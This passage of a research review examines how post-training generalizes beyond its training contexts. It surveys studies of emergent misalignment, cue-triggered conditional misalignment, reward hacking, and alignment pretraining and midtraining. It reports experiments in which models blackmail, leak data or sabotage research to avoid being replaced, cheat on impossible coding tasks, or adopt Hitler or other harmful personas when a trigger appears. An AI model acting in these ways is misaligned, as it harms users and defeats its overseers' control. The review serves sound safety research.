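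The activation result is less specific than it looks because it measures a single direction, with the instruct model at one end and the base model at the other. Weakening the Assistant could move a model toward the base end even if the model had also moved far in an unrelated direction. Several other observations better distinguish the two explanations.

If a misaligned model has simply gone back to its base model's behavior, the two should misbehave on the same questions and to about the same extent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen models. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, all seven misaligned models had harmlessness scores that differed significantly from the base model's. On 1,414 general questions, three out of five did. The scores for individual questions were correlated at only about 0.3, so the base model's score accounts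 for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's. The correlation may partly reflect the fact that some questions tend to get bad answers from any model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query and never refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure at the start, because of a few narrow problems, and the new training made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Loss of refusal training can't explain that result, but this model still had an assistant's character to lose. A base model has neither refusal training nor an assistant's character. Zhang and colleagues mention later work by Betley's group in which emergent misalignment seemed to arise in pretrained models too, which would count strongly against explaining it purely as a loss of post-training.

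*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This fits the view that such training removes alignment a model already has, since these models had more to lose. They may also be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified features that became less active after training on bad advice. The largest drop was in an "assistant persona" feature, which is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring that feature's activity brought every misaligned model below 1% on the misalignment measure. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, whereas strengthening the toxic persona feature readily made it misaligned.

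This difference is the best evidence that both explanations are partly right. The bad training seems to weaken the Assistant, which had been suppressing other behavior, and to strengthen particular dark characters. Losing the Assistant doesn't seem to be enough on its own. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in four open models, where features for deception and sarcasm grew stronger and features for the assistant's identity grew weaker.

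A forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, reports that GPT-4o judged the insecure-code model's answers far more likely to be human-written than its own. Both accounts predict this, because a model would sound more human whether it had lost its assistant's manner or taken on a human villain's.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the characters exist before the bad training. Using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before that training, Nadaf compared the model's activations on identical text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and as cautious. The differences shared a few directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model's activations produced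 misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results strongly suggest that the bad training used something already in the model. They don't show that it came from pretraining, since this model had already gone through post-training. Blocking the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have prevented most of the training from working. The best support for an origin in pretraining comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), where directions for character traits extracted from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished, post-trained model.

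### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misaligned models are not evil on every subject, as would be expected if they had switched completely to an evil character. They gave 822 ordinary user prompts to models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the bad training data. The farther a prompt was from that average, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

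The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer with the best result. Still, one would expect this pattern from the spillover between similar prompts described in the first section.

The form of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also tried to reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" from its activations. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%, so the two datasets evidently don't strengthen exactly the same misaligned character.

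Training can also damage the characters a model plays, which conflicts with the idea that it only changes how likely the model is to play each one. Costa and Vicente had their models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became much less consistent. But fine-tuning on secure code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48% and caused much of the inconsistency too, so fine-tuning on any code seems to do part of the damage.

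Misalignment can look easier to remove than it is. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% within 35 steps of four examples each. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

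*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether the recovery holds in every context. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. On the standard questions, misaligned answers fell almost to zero. When a system prompt about coding came before the questions, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight were still misaligned.

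The odds calculation predicts roughly this result. "Behave well" and "behave well unless the prompt resembles the insecure-code data" give the same replies to ordinary chat prompts, so examples of good chat can't favor one over the other. However, the good examples also reduced misalignment under the coding prompt. In a pure mixture, they would have left behavior under that prompt unchanged, but in a real network some of the correction carries over to it.

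## Behavior in contexts that post-training did not cover

When an assistant behaves well in chat and badly elsewhere, it's tempting to conclude that it has fallen back on its pretraining prior. But post-training can also cause bad behavior in contexts it didn't cover. Suppose a model that manages a company's email forwards a confidential file to a stranger who asks for it. This could have happened in at least three ways:

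- The model returned to the base distribution. Post-training changed little in this context, so the model does what its base version would have done.
- The model carried a trained habit too far. Post-training rewarded it for giving chat users what they ask for, and it treats the stranger the same way.
- The model learned a new conditional policy. Training rewarded caution in chats and speed in tasks with tools, so the model protects files in chat but forwards them when it has tools.

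When a model behaves in an unwanted way in a context that post-training did not cover, the remedy depends on the cause. If the trained behavior did not carry over, the developer needs to extend training to the new context. If the model applies a trained habit where it doesn't belong, it needs examples of when not to apply it. If some feature switches the behavior, the developer has to find that feature.

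Running the base model in the same context helps show whether the assistant has returned to base behavior or learned the behavior in post-training. If, for example, both models forward files 40% of the time, and on much the same requests, the assistant has probably returned to base behavior. If the base model forwards them 10% of the time and the assistant 60%, post-training must have made forwarding more likely. Few studies make this comparison, partly because a base model needs a carefully written prompt to act as an assistant at all.

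### What a base model comparison can reveal

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included base models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained some models on Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries, and trained others on answers to engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama 3.1 8B's text to a human-written reference. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt.

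| Training | Reddit (trained) | News (untrained) | Engineering (trained) | Cooking (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 54.9% | 62.0% |

DPO and GRPO both raised the model's score on news summaries from 16% to almost 60%. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO transfers poorly between Reddit and news summaries, because DPO's model scored 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, compared with only 4 points lower for GRPO. DPO's gap is larger because its Reddit score was much higher.

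The DPO-trained model's similar scores on engineering and cooking overstate how well training transferred, because the base model already scored 61.4% on cooking. The style learned in training did spread to cooking, but it didn't affect the judge's preferences, so training added practically nothing to the score. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the trained model wrote about fat, smoke and fire risk, much as an engineer might.

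### Good conduct in chat, misconduct with tools

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear case of safety training that didn't generalize far enough. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks where it could get a high reward by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave it RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts.

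*Conditional misalignment* reports that this training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests. In agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a series of actions, up to 70% of the misalignment remained. That was the worst result among several tests, so it isn't typical.

The baseline here is the same model before safety training. Most of the misconduct appeared during reinforcement learning, after pretraining, so the misconduct that persisted in the agentic tests was largely the effect of an earlier stage of post-training. Together, the two stages produced a conditional policy in which the model behaved well in chat but badly in some tasks with tools.

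The effects of chat training can extend past this boundary, as they did when Kutasov and colleagues trained on chats about ethical dilemmas. The two results may differ because advice on a dilemma teaches a model something about how to weigh a decision, while ordinary chat training may teach it only what a good chat reply looks like. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and their earlier training also differed.

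### Behavior tied to a cue

*Conditional misalignment* shows that a much smaller difference between contexts can be enough. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked the models general questions with and without a cue from the bad examples. In one mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish.

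| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of preparing a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

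The first row gives the result for a single question, about being bored on a trip, and the other rows give averages over eight questions. GPT-4o trained on code requested for teaching showed almost no effect, at 0.3%, so the results depend on the model.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the ordinary GPT models, not with pretrained base models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the coding prompt. When given a cue, the fine-tuned models showed the usual broad pattern of emergent misalignment. The good examples apparently taught the models where to behave well without removing the bad behavior elsewhere.

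The order of training seems to matter a lot. In the experiment described in the previous section, where the good chats came after the insecure code, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with 22.3% for the mixture.

A fixed system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) can also act as a cue. In one experiment, researchers trained models on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Those 90 answers used a distinctive format. When a test question used the same format, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time.

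The researchers then tried inoculation prompting by adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. Most of the new models almost never called themselves Hitler when tested without that prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models, so they were evidently responding to more than the instruction's meaning.

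The same thing could happen to a trait the developer wants. If every training example of careful record-keeping uses the same system prompt, the model may keep careful records only when that prompt is present.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and two changes to the training data weakened the link between the prompt and misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the exact training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and eliminated it under similar but harmless prompts. Including written reasoning reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain why inoculation prompting worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used both the model's own replies and written reasoning and reported a 75 to 90% reduction in misalignment.

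### Habits that appear in the wrong place

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how accidental patterns in these datasets can become habits in the model. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

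Murray and colleagues found similar mistakes in Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples correct questions that credit an invention to the wrong person, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether these examples caused the mistakes, the researchers retrained models with different amounts of this data. Removing the corrections or adding questions about real inventions reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

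Formatting alone can also trigger a habit. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for formatting formulas, and 65% of the replies use SymPy, a Python tool. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it sometimes invents the output. When researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their content, SymPy use rose by half and accuracy fell. The habit persisted after Tülu 3's later reinforcement learning on maths.

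Murray and colleagues didn't compare Tülu 3 with its Llama base model, but changing the training data tests more directly where the false denials came from. It's much less clear how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers found them with an automated search for prompts that cause failures. The failures usually survived rewording, with average rates in the tens of percent, but those rates apply only to prompts the search had already selected.

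These habits also make overreach harder to distinguish from a conditional policy, since every habit is triggered by some context. I would still separate the two by what has gone wrong. Tülu 3 applies a useful correction to a question that doesn't need one, whereas the fish-recipe model switches to different behavior when a prompt mentions the sea.

Training on appropriate answers can also lead a model to carry a behavior into contexts where it is wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen assistants on 1,000 appropriate answers at a time. They then asked similarly structured questions about a context where the same behavior would be wrong. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

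| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Handling users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Advice on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

"Before" refers to the released assistant, so this study has no pretrained base model either. A general loss of post-training is still unlikely to explain the damage, because it was mostly confined to the matching subject. No model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the questions researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, so a developer who ran only general safety tests would probably miss the problem.

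The test questions deliberately mirrored the training questions, so this is close to a worst case. Rewording them reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it. Before fine-tuning, a model's activations for the training and test questions were very similar, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions, which may explain the misalignment. When Bakman and colleagues made the model's representations of the two kinds of question less similar during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. This is the spillover between similar prompts described in the first section.

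### Judgments that follow the pretraining prior

Among these studies, older work on reward models shows pretraining's influence most clearly. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-30B to judge which of two replies follows an instruction better. They tested it across 69 changes of context, such as from programming to American history or from ordinary instructions to ones that offer a bribe.

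The trained judge was compared with a simple rule that chose whichever reply was more predictable to the base model. The judge was right 66% of the time on average, but it agreed with the rule 70% of the time. Two unrelated judges that were each right 66% of the time would agree on only about 55% of pairs. The trained judge also tended to do badly where the rule did badly (correlation 0.7).

Some of the results looked like impressive generalization. For example, a judge trained on Python problems was right on 84% of history questions. But a judge trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient replies when the prompt offered \$100 for disobeying. It seems to have learned to recognize something like a plausible human reply, which usually follows the instruction.

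This isn't quite a return to the base distribution, because a reward model's final layer starts with random weights and so doesn't favor predictable text by default. Clymer and colleagues also found little evidence that the model learns to use predictability itself as a cue. They suggest that fine-tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining data, though they call their evidence weak. If they're right, pretraining influences which rule a model learns as well as what it does when no rule applies.

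Safety training has generally covered fewer languages and formats than pretraining, but models can still behave well where coverage is limited. Clymer and colleagues mention that InstructGPT followed Spanish and programming instructions well, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either.

### Narrow training with wide effects

A little training can be enough to give a base model general behavior. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on a single kind of task, then gave them a wide range of ordinary requests. The table shows how often a judge preferred these models' replies to those of the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples, with 50% indicating equal quality.

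| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 Python tasks | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,030 LIMA replies without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model trained only to write poems answered in prose when asked about American state names. It neither reverted to the base model's behavior nor applied the habit it was trained on. Some traces of training did remain in other cases. A model trained on maths often ended unrelated answers with the four hash signs and number that mark a final answer in its training data, and it used the full maths style on requests that closely resembled maths problems.

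The models trained on chess were the exception, overgeneralizing from their training and answering nearly every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this happened partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, so the models learned a very predictable opening.

The base models seem to have needed only a small change to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave the right reply to a request a higher probability than a good reply to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The researchers also got a 24.4% win rate from the base model by adding three handwritten rules. These rules gradually raised the probability of ending the reply, discouraged repeated words and adjusted the probabilities of 15 tokens.

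These tests changed the subject but kept the same markers for the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the test prompts were more like the training prompts than the difference between poems and recipes might suggest. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included instructions and answers, but the results were similar for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any. However, the experiment measures helpfulness on ordinary requests, and a model can learn to answer requests without learning which ones to decline.

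*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether good conduct can spread in a similar way. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They gave a second model the same amount of training on only the standard data.

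The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it evidently still cheated often. Health advice and coding differ in subject and format, so this is strong evidence that post-training can affect behavior well outside its training prompts.

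The study compared two post-trained models, so it measures what the health conversations added, not how far the finished model had moved from its base version. In a separate check, the researchers used conversations from many subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the rewarded behavior seems to matter more than exposure to the conversations.

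A model trained on beneficial behavior in many subjects improved by an average of 9.1 points across 53 tests, but by only 3.6 points on the 16 that used data from real users, which may be a better guide to its behavior after release. Some of the improvement could come from caution, since the model refused 23.9% of the time on alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

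Post-training can also have broad, unintended effects. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict each participant's next response from transcripts of psychological experiments, using data from 208,021 people and about 26 million responses. Post-trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted responses less accurately than their base versions in every domain, from language to decision-making.

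Transcripts of button presses are far from ordinary chat requests. Researchers compared post-trained models with their base versions on these transcripts and found that post-training changed the predictions consistently but only slightly, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. If the models had simply fallen back on the pretraining prior in this unfamiliar format, the difference should have been close to zero.

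Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Part of the reason may be that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people in experiments often make mistakes. Binz and colleagues also checked for overconfidence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the assistants' most likely predictions were also less accurate.

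### When a trained behavior spreads

No single experiment explains why some behaviors spread and others don't, but the results suggest that it depends partly on whether the model can tell the contexts apart. This ability can help or hurt. Bakman and colleagues' models needed to distinguish farm animals from people and often failed to. The fish-recipe model distinguished fish from other food very well, which hid its misalignment.

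A difference between contexts matters most when it predicts the right reply during training. In Tülu 3's data, LaTeX appears in 23% of prompts in the set that often uses SymPy and in 0.07% of prompts in other maths sets. If the two groups were equally large, a prompt with LaTeX would have a 99.7% chance of coming from the SymPy set. Using this cue would help a model predict its training replies, even though LaTeX has nothing to do with whether SymPy is available. Similarly, if safety examples are always chats and examples with tools reward only finishing the task, the presence of tools becomes a reliable cue for ignoring safety.

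Behavior also seems to spread more easily when it fits a general rule the model already has. Base models can already match replies to requests, which may be why training on poems and maths problems was enough to bring out instruction following. Training on honest health advice may likewise strengthen a general tendency toward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider this possibility central to their results. It also makes it hard to tell whether two tests are unrelated, since a test of deception in coding may depend on the same tendency as a test of truthful medical advice.

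The same mechanism can spread bad behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that inoculation prompting works by breaking an association, learned in pretraining, between cheating and being a bad character. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that the method works less well when this association is stronger. Its results are consistent with this explanation. Nearly 100% of answers claimed to be Hitler under the training prompt, but rates of misalignment were much lower for insecure code and obvious lies. However, these experiments used different measures and training data, so they aren't a clean test.

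Varied training data helps mainly when it keeps the model from learning the wrong rule. Hewitt and colleagues needed only one kind of task, and Jagadeesh and colleagues needed only one subject. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably fix the privacy problem that Bakman and colleagues studied, but 50 examples about users' private data brought misalignment back to its original level. Those 50 examples showed the model that advice on research data doesn't apply to everyone's data. Similarly, the questions about real inventions showed Tülu 3 where its habit of denying things doesn't apply.

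A few well-chosen examples can therefore do more than thousands of general ones, but only if the developer knows which distinction the model fails to make. Bakman and colleagues knew the distinction because they had designed their test to expose it. A developer preparing a model to manage a company's email would have to work out which requests the model fails to distinguish even though they need different replies, and which incidental features of the training data could lead it to treat cases differently when it should treat them the same.

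## Changing the pretraining prior before post-training begins

A developer who can't list those distinctions in advance could instead try to change the base model so that it already behaves well in contexts that post-training doesn't cover. This would also test whether models fall back on their pretraining prior in those contexts. If they do, two base models with different priors should still behave differently there after identical post-training.

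Several groups ran versions of this experiment in 2026. New documents clearly changed models' answers to questions that resembled the documents. Their effect on models using tools was large in some studies and absent in others.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

Fiction and AI safety research on the web describe many AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. A base model may draw on these descriptions when it has to write the part of an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment. The paper defines a model's alignment prior as how likely the base model is to behave well or badly when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. The alignment prior is one part of the pretraining prior and can differ between personas.

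Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main models differed in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model saw whatever the web text contained.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, or about 9% of the pretraining data, and other web text replaced it.
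- The misalignment model saw the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose a harmful action. These made up about 1% of its training tokens.
- The alignment model saw a similar number of documents in which AIs face the same situations and choose well.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from a textbook. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order.

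On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the misalignment model 51% and the alignment model 9%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations from Olmo 3's data and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of replies. The table shows the misaligned choices on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. It includes models trained on the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end.

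| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| Misalignment, very end | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Alignment, throughout | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| Alignment, very end | 0.6% | 13.5% |

Post-training hardly changed the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's safety data is mostly about harmful requests from users, whereas these questions are about AIs that deceive people or seek power, so they are a fair example of a context that post-training covers poorly. The gap between the unfiltered model and the model with alignment documents throughout was 34 points before post-training and 29 afterwards, roughly as expected if the prior determines behavior in such contexts.

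The misalignment model doesn't fit this explanation. Before post-training, it made misaligned choices as often as the unfiltered model, but the same post-training halved its misaligned choices. If post-training had favored the aligned action equally strongly in every model, then by the formula for the RLHF optimum in the first section, it would have multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by the same factor in each. The actual factors were 0.97 for the unfiltered model, 0.35 for the misalignment model and 1.7 for the alignment model. Post-training evidently did affect the answers to these questions, and its effect depended on the model's earlier training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

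Further training on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions left the misalignment rates about where post-training had put them, with no drift back toward the base models' rates. This counts against the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predicted. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

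The test questions were easy in one respect, since they presented the choice openly and the model answered with a letter. The models were too small for tests with tools, post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the researchers had the resources for only one run per model. The match between documents and questions probably matters too. Misalignment fell much less with novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion than with documents about high-stakes decisions.

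### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers made three versions of the model. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs acting well (about 340 million tokens), another on as many documents about AIs acting badly, and the third on neither set.

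Each version then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. This makes the experiment a demanding test of the prior's influence, since no safety training covered any of the test contexts.

On the two-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the versions ranked in the expected order, with training on aligned documents giving the best results and training on misaligned documents the worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

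The seven chat tests covered topics such as deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Models trained on the aligned documents and those trained on the misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The former did better on blackmail, and the latter did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every chat test, both scored at least as well as models trained on neither set of documents.

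In the agentic tests, models had opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding tasks. The version with aligned documents did best on two tests, which involved collusion with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document. On average, the three versions didn't differ significantly.

In both the chat and the agentic tests, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. In chat, alignment improved during this training on every test except blackmail, although the training rewarded only correct answers to maths, coding and reasoning problems. It isn't clear why. Better reasoning might help a model notice that an action would do harm, or notice that it is being tested.

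OpenAI has no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes led to better behavior than aligned ones. One hypothesis is that reading about alignment failures makes them more salient, so the model learns good tendencies faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that they tried only one kind of document, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents inserted earlier might have a more lasting effect. They also note that the documents could have made the models better at recognizing tests rather than better behaved.

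A gap remained on the two-choice questions after the same reinforcement learning, so the training did not remove all of the documents' effect. In the agentic tests, reinforcement learning may have overridden that effect, or the documents may never have had one.

### Explaining the principles before demonstrating them

Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment in the first section, use documents for a different purpose. Developers often describe how a model should behave in a model spec or constitution, then fine-tune the model on examples of that behavior, but the examples usually fit several principles. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it before it trains on the examples.

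In the cheese experiment, the researchers also trained models on the documents and general instruction data without the cheese chats. These models showed the intended values less consistently. So the cheese chats strengthened the documents' values rather than just leaving them unchanged, even on subjects unrelated to cheese.

A more realistic test uses the email scenario from the first section, in which the model could prevent its replacement by leaking data or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Their demonstrations were all single-turn chats without tools. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

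| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone also did much worse than the combination. The researchers ran this test on models that already had instruction training, so they were changing existing assistants rather than base models.

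The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B with 41 million tokens of documents. But the advantage shrank for Qwen3-32B as demonstrations with written reasoning increased. With up to 80,000 of them, the model came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. Li and colleagues think this suggests the method might not keep its advantage under heavy reasoning training.

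Explaining the reasons for safety rules seems to make a model less likely to reinterpret them to justify harmful actions. When the spec contained only five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length cut it to 12%.

Kutasov and colleagues used similar documents to test their proposal that Claude 4 models had fallen back on their pretraining prior. They first found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. They then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small, general set of chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%,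 although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini | 32 billion parameters |
| Documents | AIs choosing well or badly | From the same collection | Principles and reasons |
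| Tokens of documents | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | 340 million | 41 million |
| Inserted | Throughout, or late in base training | After pretraining | After instruction training |
| Training that followed | General assistant training | Reasoning training | Demonstrations of the principles |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice, chat, agentic | Agentic |
| Effect | Large | Moderate, inconsistent, none on average | Large |

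Model size doesn't explain the differences in results well. Kutasov and colleagues got large effects in Claude models, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits improved its results on most of their safety tests. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that bad behavior belongs only in a specially marked context, then fine-tuned them on harmful advice with that mark. In a 120-billion-parameter model, this cut broad misalignment outside the marked context from 41% to 17%. The result didn't carry over reliably to the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models in the same family, so details of the training setup may matter more than size.

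The type of document probably matters more. An explanation of why honesty matters applies to many decisions, while a story about an AI that reports a security flaw shows only one. But describing a principle is often not enough. At Google DeepMind, early versions of the midtrained model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a seven-clause charter for assigning trading runs to crews, then gave them demonstrations of five of the clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller still when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

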